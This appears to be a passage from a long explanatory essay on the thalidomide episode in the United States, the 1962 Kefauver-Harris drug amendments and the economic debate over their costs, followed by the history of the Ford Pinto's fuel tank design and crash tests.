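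The company would not do another study, but it offered to state on the label that the drug's effects in pregnancy were unknown. In September 1961 it brought a group of its investigators to a meeting with the FDA to pressure the agency. The investigators criticized the agency until someone asked whether thalidomide was safe in pregnancy, and they saw that the data did not exist. Murray argued that any problem would already have come to light because the drug was so widely used. By then thousands of injured children had been born, but nobody had publicly linked their injuries to the drug.

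On 30 November 1961 Murray telephoned to say that Grünenthal was withdrawing thalidomide in Germany because of a possible link to birth defects. Kelsey admitted that she was "very surprised". Merrell stopped its trials but did not withdraw its application until 8 March 1962.

### The pills already in circulation

The 1938 law stopped Merrell from selling thalidomide, but not from giving it away. A company did not need permission to test a drug on people. It only had to submit the results when it applied to sell the drug.

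Before Merrell did so, the Philadelphia company Smith, Kline & French gave thalidomide to nearly 70 doctors in 1956 and 1957, in pills marked only with a code number. Its researchers decided that the drug did not work well enough, and the company never applied to sell it. These details come from Pulse Uganda's *The Unseen Survivors of Thalidomide Want to Be Heard*, a reprint of a 2020 New York Times article.

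Merrell's trial was far larger. Tantibanchachai reports that it involved more than 2.5 million tablets and over 1,200 doctors, and that at least 207 of the patients were pregnant. The marketing department ran part of the trial. A handbook told salesmen not to "sacrifice having an important man evaluate Kevadon for the sake of case histories", and the salesmen assured doctors that there was no need to record which patients took the pills. An internal FDA memo of October 1962, quoted in the survivors' account, *The True Story of Thalidomide in the US*, called the trial a "sample promotion scheme" rather than a genuine investigation.

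While the FDA was reviewing the application, it knew almost nothing about how widely Merrell had distributed the drug, because the application named only a few dozen investigators. After the news from Germany, Merrell warned 37 American doctors, according to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?*. Kelsey assumed that only these doctors had the drug. She began to doubt this in March 1962, when the company's letters mentioned a second, wider mailing.

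In early April the heart specialist Helen Taussig, just back from six weeks in Germany, showed her photographs and case histories of the injured children. The FDA then demanded a full list of the doctors and received it on 25 April. It did not order its field offices to interview all of them until late July, after the Washington Post ran a front-page story about Kelsey. On 1 August President Kennedy told women to check their medicine cabinets. This was eight months after the German withdrawal, and the FDA was partly to blame for the delay.

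Gwen Riechmann's mother was one of Nulsen's patients. She took a single dose of thalidomide from him in about October 1961, nearly a year after Kelsey first refused to approve the drug. Riechmann was born the following May with shortened arms and clubbed feet.

FDA lawyers listed 24 violations of the law by Richardson-Merrell and sent the case to the Department of Justice in July 1963. The department decided 14 months later that prosecution was "neither warranted nor desirable". The New York Times' *The Story of Thalidomide in the U.S., Told Through Documents* (2020) reports that the department said in its letter that Kevadon had harmed only one American baby, and that somebody wrote "Not correct" in the margin.

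### How many American children did it injure?

The official count of children harmed by thalidomide in the United States is 17. The FDA found these cases by questioning the doctors on Merrell's list and looking at birth statistics. According to the survivors' account, nine of the mothers had taken American samples and eight had obtained the drug abroad or from a relative who had travelled. Kelsey remembered ten in the first group and "seven or more" in the second.

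Kelsey thought there were probably not many more, but she did not claim the count was complete. Doctors had handed out the pills casually, often without telling patients the drug was experimental. Some parents did not want publicity, and nobody could count the miscarriages and stillbirths.

The FDA's files give a stronger reason to think that 17 is too low. The investigators wanted to build a case against Richardson-Merrell, so they dropped reports that would not help in court. They concluded that thalidomide from the trial had injured one child, but dropped the case because the doctor had prescribed the drug to the mother's father, who passed it on to her. Some doctors denied handing out the drug or refused to talk, and Nulsen would not cooperate either. The agency's Cincinnati office pursued reports of about 40 births connected with him. The office never confirmed the figure of 40, but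 it did establish that at least five babies he delivered had malformations. Thalidomide may not have caused all five, but that is a lot for one doctor when the official total for all American samples is nine.

In Scientific American's *Sixty Years Later, and Thalidomide Is Still With Us*, Vanderbes estimates that about 100 survivors are alive today. Most will never be able to prove that thalidomide caused their injuries. At least 25 genetic syndromes can cause similar arm defects, according to *A history of thalidomide in India*, and few patients have any record of what their mothers took. Carolyn Sampson, who was born in 1962 with shortened arms, had a laboratory test old pills her mother had kept, but it could not tell whether they were thalidomide. Her mother's doctor was not on the FDA's lists. She and about 50 others sued the companies from 2011 onwards and largely failed, mainly because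 the legal deadline had passed long before. The outcome of these cases is therefore weak evidence of what caused the injuries.

The figure of 207 pregnant patients may leave out women who did not yet know they were pregnant when they took the drug. A doctor who kept no records would not have found out later that they had been pregnant.

The true number is therefore very probably higher than 17, and 100 survivors is plausible but unproven. Even several hundred would be a small fraction of the toll in West Germany, which had less than a third of America's population.

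### Law, judgement and luck

The 1938 law was essential. Without it, nothing would have stopped Merrell from selling its five tons of thalidomide in the autumn of 1960.

But the law did not guarantee a refusal. Canada licensed the same drug from the same company, and Time's *The Thalidomide Disaster* reported in August 1962 that at least 56 deformed babies had been born there. Taussig was convinced that American regulators would have let thalidomide through under the rules of the time, which did not require tests on pregnant animals. A company that had prepared its clinical reports more carefully might have met Kelsey's first objections without learning anything about birth defects.

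So the outcome depended a good deal on who read the application. The FDA's short official biography, *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, credits Kelsey with resisting constant pressure and refusing to accept inadequate evidence. She deserves that credit, since other reviewers of the period often approved applications that were just as weak. But Geismar and Oyama also found faults in the application, and Kelsey's superiors could have replaced her and did not. Her most distinctive contribution was probably the question about pregnancy, which came from her own research.

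Timing mattered at least as much. Merrell obtained its licence in 1958 but did not apply to the FDA until 1960. If it had applied a year earlier, Kelsey would not yet have been at the agency, and Florence's letter would have come too late to affect the review. The review also ended luckily. By the autumn of 1961 Merrell had agreed to warn about both nerve damage and pregnancy on the label. Kelsey says the company "never quite satisfied our demands", but the FDA had accepted similar pregnancy disclaimers for other drugs. If Lenz had needed another year to find the cause of the birth defects, thalidomide might well have gone on sale in America with a warning that many women would have read too late.

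Kelsey said that her objections were "really on theoretical grounds", because nobody had shown that the drug was safe. She never claimed to have foreseen the birth defects. Her refusals kept thalidomide off the US market while doctors in Germany and Australia discovered its effects in children who had already been injured.

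## What did drug law change after thalidomide, and at what cost?

President Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments on 10 October 1962, ten weeks after he told women to check their medicine cabinets for thalidomide. The new law required full approval of drugs before they could be sold in the United States. Without that requirement, Kelsey had had to hold up thalidomide by sending a series of letters under a 60-day deadline. Within about ten years, economists and pharmacologists were arguing that the law did patients more harm than good.

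### What the law required

The best-known change was that companies had to show a drug's efficacy. The U.S. Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962) required "substantial evidence" that a drug would have the effect claimed on its label. This evidence had to come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, including trials on people. In a controlled trial, doctors compare patients who take the drug with similar patients who take a dummy pill or another treatment. Without that comparison, they cannot tell whether patients recovered because of the drug or would have recovered anyway. The FDA's historian John Swann explains that the agency came to expect randomised, double-blind trials, in which patients are assigned to treatments at random and neither they nor their doctors know who is getting the drug.

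Before 1962, the FDA considered efficacy for some drugs but could not demand proof of it. The political scientist David Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), quotes a former commissioner who said that the agency had to consider efficacy for lifesaving drugs because insulin would have failed a strict test of safety alone. The new law also applied to older drugs, which the FDA had to go back and assess, as its *Drugs and Foods Under the 1938 Act and Its Amendments* describes. When manufacturers sued, the federal district court in Delaware confirmed in *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson* (1970) that the agency could withdraw drugs approved before 1962 if they lacked evidence of efficacy.

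The amendments gave the FDA 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing. A drug could no longer go on sale just because the agency had missed the deadline. If the FDA refused approval after a hearing, the company could appeal to a federal court.

The new rules on trials were a direct response to what Merrell had done. It had supplied thalidomide to more than 1,200 doctors, whereas no earlier experimental drug in the United States had gone to more than 200 doctors or 5,000 patients, according to EBSCO's *Thalidomide Tragedy Prompts Passage of the Kefauver-Harris Amendment*. The FDA could now require animal test results before anyone gave a new drug to people. Each doctor in a trial had to sign an agreement to supervise the patients and not to pass the drug on to other doctors, and the company had to keep records and report the results.

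Doctors also had to tell patients that a drug was experimental and obtain their consent, unless the doctor thought this was "not feasible" or against the patient's interests. This exception was a large loophole because the doctor running the trial decided when to use it.

After a drug was approved, its maker had to keep records of how patients fared and report to the FDA. If the drug posed an imminent danger to the public, the government could suspend its approval immediately, without the slow procedure that had made Kelsey's colleagues so careful about approving drugs. The law also set standards for drug factories and moved control of prescription-drug advertising from the Federal Trade Commission to the FDA.

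According to Seidman, Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a new drug in 1938 and 430 pages for another in 1958. Its 1962 application for a contraceptive ran to 12,370 pages, and its 1968 application for an anaesthetic ran to about 72,000, in 167 volumes. The law can't account for the whole increase, because these were very different drugs and the contraceptive application came before the new rules took effect.

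### An efficacy law passed because of a safety scandal

The amendments began as a campaign about drug prices. In 1959 Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, opened hearings on drug companies' enormous mark-ups. A former company executive complained to the subcommittee about misleading advertising, then added that some of the products didn't work. This surprised people, Swann says, and efficacy became part of the inquiry.

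Kefauver introduced his bill in 1961. The drug industry, the American Medical Association and many medical researchers opposed it, and the White House did not support it at first. By the summer of 1962 the bill was losing momentum, so Kefauver and his staff leaked the story of Kelsey and thalidomide to the Washington Post. Congress passed a much revised bill less than three months after the story appeared. According to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, the bill had by then lost most of its provisions to increase price competition.

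Kefauver did not get the law on prices that he had wanted. Instead, public fear of a dangerous drug led to a law best known for banning ineffective ones. *New Rules for New Drugs* describes the resulting system as "born of scandal". Yet thalidomide would probably have passed a fair test of its efficacy as a sedative. Smith, Kline & French had found it disappointing, but millions of Europeans took it and were satisfied.

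Two drug researchers, William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, thought the new law would not have stopped thalidomide, because so much depended on the strain of rodent in the tests. They are quoted in an article from the Cato Institute (2024), a think tank that favours free markets. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* (2026) calls the amendments "crisis-driven regulatory panic" and argues that they tied drug development to tests on rats and mice, which would have missed thalidomide's harm.

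That criticism applies better to laboratory habits than to the law. The safety provisions required tests "by all methods reasonably applicable" and did not name any species, and pregnant rabbits show the damage clearly. But the critics are right that the amendments did not guarantee the crucial experiment, since the provisions on safety and on trials do not mention pregnancy.

The controls on trials are much easier to defend as a response to thalidomide. If they had been in force in 1960, Merrell's salesmen could not have given doctors pills and told them they did not need to keep records. Fewer pregnant women would have received the drug, and the FDA would have known whom to warn.

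### Britain, West Germany and the European Community

Britain set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs in 1963, and it began work in 1964. At first, companies agreed voluntarily not to test or sell a drug without the committee's consent. Doctors were also asked to report suspected side effects. A 1968 law replaced this arrangement with compulsory licences, and Britain added an efficacy requirement in 1971, according to Danzon and Keuffel's 2014 review of the economic research, *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry*.

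In January 1965 the European Community, then six countries, adopted a directive requiring medicines to be authorised by a member state before sale, based on evidence of their quality, safety and efficacy. West Germany, where most of the injured children lived, was slow to comply. It had introduced simple registration of drugs in 1961 and tightened its rules on testing in 1964, but it did not require full approval until a 1976 law took effect in 1978. That law also made manufacturers liable for serious injuries from their drugs even when they were not at fault. Since 1995 a single European agency has reviewed many new drugs for the European Union.

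For most of the 1960s Britain checked the safety of new drugs but did not require proof that they worked, so researchers could judge the American law by comparing the two countries.

### Peltzman's case against the amendments

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the first serious attempt to add up the costs and benefits. He began with the number of new chemical entities, drugs whose active ingredient nobody had sold before. For the years before 1962, he modeled this number as depending on growth in demand for drugs. According to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a text by critics of the FDA, the model matched those years well and predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962 if the law had not changed. Companies introduced about 16 a year.

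Losing 25 drugs a year would not matter if they were all useless, so Peltzman looked for signs that doctors had been wasting money on useless drugs. He reasoned that if companies were fooling doctors about new drugs, the doctors would eventually notice and demand would fall. He compared demand shortly after each drug's launch with demand four years later and found little difference. He concluded that there had been little waste for the law to prevent.

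According to Seidman, Peltzman calculated that consumers saved about $100 million a year by not buying ineffective drugs. By his figures, they lost $300 million to $400 million because fewer drugs reached the market and companies could tell doctors less about them, and another $50 million because established drugs faced less competition. The net loss was $250 million to $350 million a year. The Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, quotes Peltzman comparing this loss to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on every prescription.

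His conclusions about safety were more tentative. He thought the amendments had not yet prevented much harm or delayed any extraordinary advance. But he suggested that society would probably be better off accepting a higher risk of another disaster like thalidomide in exchange for getting important drugs sooner.

The weakest part of the study is its test for useless drugs. Peltzman assumed that doctors learn from experience whether a drug works, but Seidman points out that they generally can't without large controlled experiments. A doctor who prescribes a worthless pill for a condition that clears up in a week will see most patients improve and may go on prescribing it for decades. Steady sales are therefore weak evidence that a drug works. In a review of some 3,400 older products, the FDA had by 1984 judged more than 1,000 ineffective. Doctors' experience had not exposed these products,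 though many may have been minor, so the money wasted on them could still have been modest.

The law did not cause all of the fall in new drugs. Companies introduced 233 new chemical entities in 1957–61, 93 in 1962–66 and 76 in 1967–71, but the FDA told the Senate in 1973 that the decline had started before 1962. Peltzman knew this and had built his model partly to deal with it. The easiest discoveries may have run out, and thalidomide had made doctors and manufacturers more cautious. Danzon and Keuffel say that Peltzman may have overstated the law's costs by blaming it for the whole decline.

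The FDA also argued that the total number of new drugs was the wrong measure, because the number of truly important ones had stayed stable for 22 years. Peltzman replied that judgements of importance were highly subjective, and that an unpublished version of the agency's own list showed a significant change. A later study by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), which Danzon and Keuffel summarise, supports him. New drugs made up 20 per cent of sales of prescription-type drugs in 1957–61 but only 5.5 per cent in 1967–71. If the law had eliminated only trivial drugs, new drugs' share of sales should have fallen much less than their number, but the two fell roughly in proportion.

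Grabowski and his colleagues also made the best attempt to isolate the effect of the law, by comparing the United States with Britain. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. A shortage of promising research leads and fear of another thalidomide would have affected both countries, so the British figure gives a rough idea of what would have happened without the American law. That leaves about a twofold drop to attribute to the law. The researchers estimated that it raised the cost per new drug by a factor of 2.3.

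Even this comparison is imperfect, because British companies also wanted to sell in America. The American law may have depressed their research too, in which case its true effect was larger than the comparison shows. The comparison is still good evidence that the amendments made new drugs considerably more expensive to develop, and better evidence than the simple fall from 233 to 76. It is much weaker evidence on whether patients lost more than they gained, because that depends on which drugs never appeared.

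At the 1973 hearings, Senator Gaylord Nelson challenged Peltzman to name "just one significant drug" that Britain had and America lacked. Peltzman declined, saying he was not a pharmacologist, and Nelson told him that in that case his study was "totally useless". This was unfair because, if Peltzman was right, an important part of the loss was drugs that nobody had developed, which he could not have named.

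### The drug lag

William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, listed the drugs introduced in Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971 and found that America was well behind. People began to call this delay the "drug lag". British doctors told him that the drugs America lacked were important, while most American doctors had never heard of them. He also weighed the side effects that British patients had suffered and judged them minor compared with the benefit of having good drugs sooner.

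Heart medicine was the clearest example. The Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* reports that Britain gained several new drugs for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973, while the FDA approved none. But Seidman's interviews at the FDA suggest that much of this was due to one official, who had the power to block heart drugs, distrusted everything the companies told him and thought there were enough drugs already. The agency approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972. The law let one official cause this delay but did not require him to.

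At first the FDA denied that Americans were missing anything. In 1974 Richard Crout, who ran its Bureau of Drugs, admitted that some foreign drugs were more effective, safer or more convenient. He said that any lag in important drugs was "an inevitable result of the standards set by our laws". Wardell told senators that the agency had improved markedly.

Practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain, shows how hard such comparisons are. It had fewer effects on the lungs than the American alternative, so it suited some patients with asthma, and both Peltzman and Wardell cited it. It then turned out to damage some patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Wardell had published his verdict in January 1974, too early to take account of this. The harm from practolol does not refute his case for the other drugs on his list, but it shows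 that a drug can look like a clear benefit for years before its worst effects are known.

The delays grew longer before they shrank. Dranove and Meltzer (1994) estimated that the average time from a drug's first patent application to FDA approval rose from 3.5 years in the 1950s to almost 6 in the 1960s and 14 in the mid-1980s. The more important a drug was, the faster it reached approval, which they attributed as much to the companies' efforts as to the FDA's priorities. The United States has no longer lagged behind the main European markets in new drugs since the 1990s, and may be ahead of them.

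### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can err by approving a drug that turns out to be harmful, or by rejecting or delaying one that would have helped people. Demanding more evidence reduces the first kind of error but usually increases the second.

Suppose a company has a new heart drug. There is a 90 per cent chance that it is safe and would save 1,000 lives a year, and a 10 per cent chance that it has a hidden defect, helps nobody and would kill 10,000 people before anyone traced the deaths to it. The regulator can approve it now or ask for another year of trials, which would certainly reveal any defect.

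Approving the drug now would cause an expected 1,000 deaths, which is 10 per cent of 10,000. Waiting a year for the trial would prevent those deaths, but an expected 900 people would die without the drug, which is 90 per cent of the 1,000 it would have saved. The trial is therefore only just worth the delay. If it takes two years, the expected deaths from waiting rise to 1,800, and the regulator should approve the drug now. The regulator should also approve it now if a one-year trial would catch the defect only half the time, because the trial would then prevent only 500 expected deaths.

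Now suppose the product is a sleeping pill that saves no lives. If it is delayed, people lose some sleep, and they can take another pill instead. Even a small chance of disaster then justifies a long wait. This is why thalidomide is an easy case for caution but a poor guide to how long to test a cancer drug.

In practice, approving a harmful drug gets more attention than delaying a good one. If the regulator approves the defective heart drug, newspapers can print photographs of the victims, their families can testify, and everyone knows who signed the approval. If it delays the good one for a year, 1,000 people die whom the drug would have saved, but nobody, including their families, can identify them among that year's heart deaths.

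Alexander Schmidt, an FDA commissioner of the 1970s, said that his agency could find no congressional hearing in its history about a failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals were so frequent that it had stopped counting them. Officials who wanted to avoid criticism therefore had a reason not to approve drugs. The economist Stanley Lebergott told Nelson's subcommittee that it was choosing "one set of deaths and suffering and illness and cost against another", but only people harmed by approved drugs could send witnesses.

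Seidman compares this to spending almost without limit to rescue a trapped miner but comparatively little per life on making mines safer. The bias can therefore also lead to too little protection when nobody can identify the people a rule would save.

### What happened when review got faster

AIDS changed the politics of drug review in the 1980s, when dying patients demanded experimental drugs and, for once, the people harmed by delay could speak for themselves. In 1992 Congress responded to wider complaints about slow review with a law that let the FDA charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers. By 2010 the fees came to $573 million a year and covered 62 per cent of the cost of processing applications.

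The median time to approve a priority drug, one for a serious need that existing treatments did not meet, fell from 14.9 months in 1993 to 6.7 months in 2003. For other drugs it fell only from 27.2 months to 23.1.

Olson (2004), whose results Danzon and Keuffel report, found that the change made patients less safe. After allowing for how widely doctors used each drug and how ill the patients were, she attributed to the change a rise of 60 to 84 per cent in reports of serious side effects, and of 61 to 83 per cent in reports of side effects that ended in death. But even on assumptions that made the safety losses look as large as possible, she estimated that they cancelled only 8 per cent of the years of life patients gained by getting priority drugs sooner, or 11 per cent if she allowed for side effects that doctors did not report.

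A government audit found no significant change in how often drugs had to come off the market, though it did not control for other influences. Olson's calculation is more informative, but it depends on a separate estimate of how much new drugs lengthen life, which is hard to measure. If that estimate is even roughly right, the FDA had been taking far too long to approve drugs. Hiring more people to read applications shortened the delay, so much of it came from a shortage of reviewers rather than the standard of evidence.

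In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard professor who studies the FDA, attributes the flaws of drug review to the specific laws with which Congress tried to balance safety against speed, rather than to greedy manufacturers or inept officials. Some critics think instead that companies gained too much influence by funding the agency that regulates them.

In the largest recent estimate of the cost of delay, *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) put the cost of a half-year delay in approving COVID-19 vaccines at about a trillion dollars in the United States alone, even though the process was much faster than usual. Mulligan also identified a harm that Peltzman had left out, which is that people waiting for an approved treatment turn to remedies outside the FDA's control that may be neither safe nor effective. The trillion-dollar figure can't be applied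 to ordinary drugs, because a vaccine that can reopen an economy is an extreme case.

### Approval as a source of knowledge

Doctors learn from trials which drugs work, although Peltzman treated trials mainly as a cost. Companies have little reason to pay for that knowledge unless they are required to. A careful trial may show that a profitable drug is useless, and if it shows that the drug works, rivals with similar products may benefit too. Before 1962 a company could avoid both risks by collecting testimonials from friendly doctors, as Merrell did.

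This production of information is central to the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's account of the FDA in *Dangerous Times* (2018). She argues that the agency sorts good drugs from bad and that, without it, much of the evidence for doing so would not exist. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) draws on her argument to suggest that similar rules could make AI companies study their own systems. Kapczynski also worries that the agency is losing this role. A 2016 federal law, the 21st Century Cures Act, encouraged it to approve drugs on less evidence but gave it no significant new powers to make companies produce good data after a drug goes on sale.

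*Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) models a related idea mathematically. In the model, a company runs an experiment whose results the regulator can see, then decides whether to submit the product or give up. The regulator approves or rejects it. Patients know that the worst products have probably been abandoned or rejected, and they have better information about those that remain. They are therefore more willing to try something new, so requiring approval can increase the use of new drugs as well as restrict their supply.

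This is plausible, but Peltzman's data don't obviously fit it. He found that initial demand for new drugs was lower after 1962, when confidence should have risen. He blamed the limits on what companies could claim in their advertising. Doctors may also have become warier after thalidomide, or exaggerated claims may have driven some of the earlier demand, in which case buying fewer new drugs was an improvement. The figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

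The strongest support for the knowledge argument is that doctors have no other practical way to get the information. Danzon and Keuffel, who take the costs of regulation seriously, conclude that the case for minimum standards of safety and efficacy before sale "remains strong", and has probably grown stronger since 1962. There are many more drugs now, older patients often take several at once, and because insurance covers much of the cost, patients have less reason to avoid drugs that do little good.

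Strict rules may even save some money by discouraging projects that are likely to fail. *Need for NAMs* (2026), a review of more than half a century of failed drug development, cites an argument that demanding requirements make companies choose their candidates more carefully, so the ones they submit are more likely to succeed. ("NAMs" are new testing methods that mostly avoid animals.) It lists the 1962 amendments as one of many influences on failure rates, along with better existing treatments and changes in trial design. After sixty years of such changes, nobody can say with much precision what the amendments alone now cost.

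### Thalidomide comes back

A lawyer at the FDA told Seidman in the 1970s that "if thalidomide cured leukemia, it would be on the market today". He meant that a regulator must weigh a drug's dangers against its benefits, and that a sedative's benefits were too small to justify the risk. The FDA later approved thalidomide to treat multiple myeloma, another blood cancer.

In 1965 Jacob Sheskin, a doctor in Israel, reported giving thalidomide as a sedative to leprosy patients with a painful inflammatory complication of the disease. It proved effective against the inflammation itself. Later research suggested other uses, and in the 1990s AIDS activists lobbied for access because the drug seemed to help with mouth ulcers and severe weight loss. On 16 July 1998 the FDA allowed an American company, Celgene, to market thalidomide for the leprosy complication. Doctors now also use it to treat multiple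 myeloma, a cancer of plasma cells in the bone marrow.

Tantibanchachai describes the unusually tight conditions attached to the approval. Doctors who prescribed the drug and their patients had to register. A woman who could become pregnant needed a negative pregnancy test before she started the drug, another test every month, and two forms of contraception.

In 1977 Seidman had complained that American drug law offered "a simple all or none choice", in which the FDA either kept a drug off the market or let every doctor prescribe it with almost no control. Wardell had wanted a middle option, with new drugs going first to doctors equipped to monitor their effects. The restrictions on thalidomide were a version of that idea, and the FDA later used them as a model for isotretinoin, an acne drug that also causes severe birth defects.

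## How was the Pinto's fuel tank designed, and what did Ford know?

Ford crash-tested the Pinto's fuel system and found that it leaked, whereas Grünenthal never ran the animal test that would have revealed thalidomide's dangers. The dispute is about which Ford managers knew of the crash-test results and why they kept the design.

Most of the evidence comes from Richard Grimshaw's lawsuit. When the California Court of Appeal upheld the judgment in 1981, it resolved every conflict in the evidence in the plaintiffs' favour and drew every reasonable inference for them, as appeal courts do when the losing side argues that the evidence was too weak. Its account therefore shows what a jury could reasonably believe, which may differ from what a neutral historian would conclude. The Ford documents that the judges quoted are firmer evidence than the testimony.

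### A rush project

Ford began designing the Pinto in 1968. Lee Iacocca, then a vice president, wanted it to weigh no more than 2,000 pounds and sell for no more than $2,000. Mother Jones reported that Ford allowed just under 25 months from conception to production, when about 43 was normal.

Much of the work could be done in parallel, but tooling, which means making the machines that stamp and press the parts, took about 18 months even in a hurry. Car companies normally began tooling when the design was nearly finished. Ford did the design and tooling at the same time and spent some $200 million on the tooling, so a change to the body could mean remaking machines and missing the launch. Production started in August 1970, so tooling must have begun by about February 1969.

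Styling came before engineering to an unusual degree. The chosen shape put the fuel tank behind the rear axle, although European and Japanese carmakers preferred to put it above the axle in cars this small. A Ford engineer told Mother Jones that the real issue was luggage space, because a tank above the axle would leave room for only one set of golf clubs.

The weight limit was probably harder to meet than the price limit. The cheapest Pinto went on sale at about $1,850, but even the lightest weighed slightly more than 2,000 pounds. Ford still had reason to watch for small increases in cost. Another of the magazine's unnamed engineers said that an extra $25 in production costs could price a subcompact out of the market.

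### How the tank failed

In a rear-end collision, the metal between the struck car's bumper and its rear axle crumples and absorbs some of the force. The Pinto had only 9 or 10 inches of this "crush space", which the court called far less than in any other American car. Its bumper was little more than a chrome strip. The car also lacked the lengthwise and crosswise steel members that stiffened the rear of every car Ford built overseas.

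In a hard enough collision, the Pinto's rear folded up and pushed the tank forward against the differential housing, the bulge in the middle of the rear axle that holds the gears. This housing had an exposed flange and a line of bolt heads that could pierce the tank. The filler pipe could also tear out and leave a hole. Then the seams between the rear wheel wells and the floor could split and let fuel into the passenger compartment.

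Lilly Gray's Pinto was six months old when it stalled. A float in the carburettor had soaked up so much petrol that it sank and flooded the engine. The driver of the Ford Galaxie behind her braked from 50 or 55 miles per hour to between 28 and 37 before he hit her car. According to the plaintiffs' expert, the flange or a bolt punctured the tank, and fuel sprayed in through gaps in the floor. Ford argued that the impact was so violent that the tank would have ruptured wherever the engineers had put it.

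Some of the court's comparisons with other cars are open to question. Byron Bloch, a safety expert, told Mother Jones that the Pinto was "almost designed to blow up". But testifying for the prosecution at Ford's later criminal trial, he agreed under cross-examination that the Pinto's bumper was about the same as those of three rival small cars, and said "they were all bad".

### The crash tests before and after launch

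Ford tested rear impacts in two ways. In a fixed-barrier test, engineers towed the car backwards into a wall. In a moving-barrier test, they hit the stationary car with a heavy block on wheels. The wall test is more severe at the same speed, because a car that is free to roll forward absorbs less of the energy. Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, report that hitting a wall at 21.5 miles per hour was considered roughly equivalent to being struck by another car at 35.

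Ford had some warning before it tested anything. In 1968, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, advised against putting a fuel tank right next to the bumper and recommended moving it above the axle, in a study that Ford partly funded. *1978*, a chapter on the Pinto in the textbook *Engineering Ethics*, describes this study and gives dates for several of the crashes.

In early 1969 engineers took three Ford Capris, small cars with the tank above the axle, and rebuilt their rears to resemble the planned Pinto. They backed one into a wall at 17.8 miles per hour. The tank's welds split, the filler pipe pulled out, the tank fell out of the car and the floor seams opened. Moving barriers hit the other two at 21 miles per hour, and both leaked. Ford also crash-tested modified Mavericks and again found the fuel system vulnerable at fairly low speeds. It made some changes before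 production began.

All of these were other cars altered to stand in for the Pinto. A 1980 article in the magazine *Regulation* also says Ford made its test prototypes by modifying existing production cars. Such tests can show that a layout is dangerous, but they are weaker evidence of how the finished car would perform.

Mother Jones reported a higher count of eleven tests before production, at an average of 31 miles per hour, in which only three tanks survived. One of the three had a plastic shield in front of it, one had a steel plate behind it, and one had a rubber lining. That average speed is hard to reconcile with the tests at 17.8 and 21 miles per hour, unless others were much faster.

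Within a few months of the launch in September 1970, Ford backed a standard Pinto into a concrete wall at about 21 miles per hour. The engineer H. P. Snider reported that the rear crushed by 18 inches, nearly twice the crush space that the court described. The filler pipe came out, and the tank also leaked from a puncture. This was probably the crash that the jury saw on film as test No. 1616. Ford conceded that the exposed bolt heads pierced the tank in that test.

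Critics accuse Ford of releasing a car that it already knew to be dangerous. Only the tests on modified cars can support that charge, because they took place before the Pinto went on sale. The test on a standard Pinto came later, so it is relevant to Ford's decision to keep selling the car unchanged.

The launch date matters less in Grimshaw's case because Ford built the Gray car in October 1971, more than a year after the launch, and had seen a real Pinto fail by then. That same month, Ford officials decided not to add any of the improvements they were studying to current Pintos until the government settled its proposed rear-impact standard.

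### What a safer tank would have cost

The court listed these changes and their cost per car:

| Change | Cost per car |
|---|---|
| Cross members in the rear structure | $1.80 |
| Rear axle with a smooth differential housing | $2.10 |
| Shield between the housing and the tank | $2.35 |
| Lengthwise side members | $2.40 |
| Stronger bumper | $2.60 |
| One shock-absorbing "flak suit" for the tank | $4.00 |
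| Tank within a tank, placed over the axle | $5.08 to $5.79 |
| Nylon bladder inside the tank | $5.25 to $8.00 |
| Eight more inches of crush space | $6.40 |
| Tank over the axle with a protective barrier | $9.95 |

The side and cross members, smooth axle, stronger bumper and extra crush space would have cost $15.30 in total. The court said they would have made the tank safe if a car the size of the Galaxie had hit the Pinto at 34 to 38 miles per hour. Adding a bladder, an inner tank or a shield would have raised that speed to between 40 and 45. A tank over the axle would have been safe at 50 or more.

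If these estimates are right, the $15.30 package would probably have protected Gray and Grimshaw, since the Galaxie hit them at no more than about 37 miles per hour. The package would have added less than 1 per cent to the car's price. Fitting it to the roughly 350,000 Pintos that Ford built in 1971 would have cost about $5.4 million.

Several of the design ideas had passed crash tests. A Pinto with two side members did not leak after hitting a wall backwards at 20 miles per hour. Tanks with rubber bladders survived at 21 miles per hour, and vehicles with the tank above the axle passed at 31.

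The prices are uncertain. They were based partly on an engineering study from February 1971, five months after the launch, which priced a tank above the axle at about $10 and a tank within a tank at about $5. The study concerned a larger car that Ford planned to build four years later. Ford objected that the study was irrelevant, but Harley Copp, the plaintiffs' main witness, testified that the figures applied equally to the Pinto. The court also did not say whether its prices included the cost of changing the tooling, which would have mattered most for moving the tank or lengthening the car.

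Tooling is a good explanation for why Ford did not move the tank once production was near, but it does little to explain why Ford left out a shield. When Ford recalled the car in 1978, it fitted a plastic shield to the front of the tank and a longer filler pipe with a better seal. Mechanics could add these parts to finished cars, so Ford would hardly have needed to rebuild its presses to include them in new ones. Mother Jones reported that Ford had rejected a plastic shield before launch because it added a dollar to the car's cost and a pound to its weight.

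### The April 1971 review

The most important Ford document in the case is exhibit 125, a financial review that engineers prepared for a product meeting in April 1971. Harold MacDonald, the group vice president for car engineering, chaired the meeting. The review covered how all Ford's cars, including the Pinto, could meet a future federal requirement on fuel leakage. The engineers assumed a test in which a barrier moving at 30 miles per hour hit the car.

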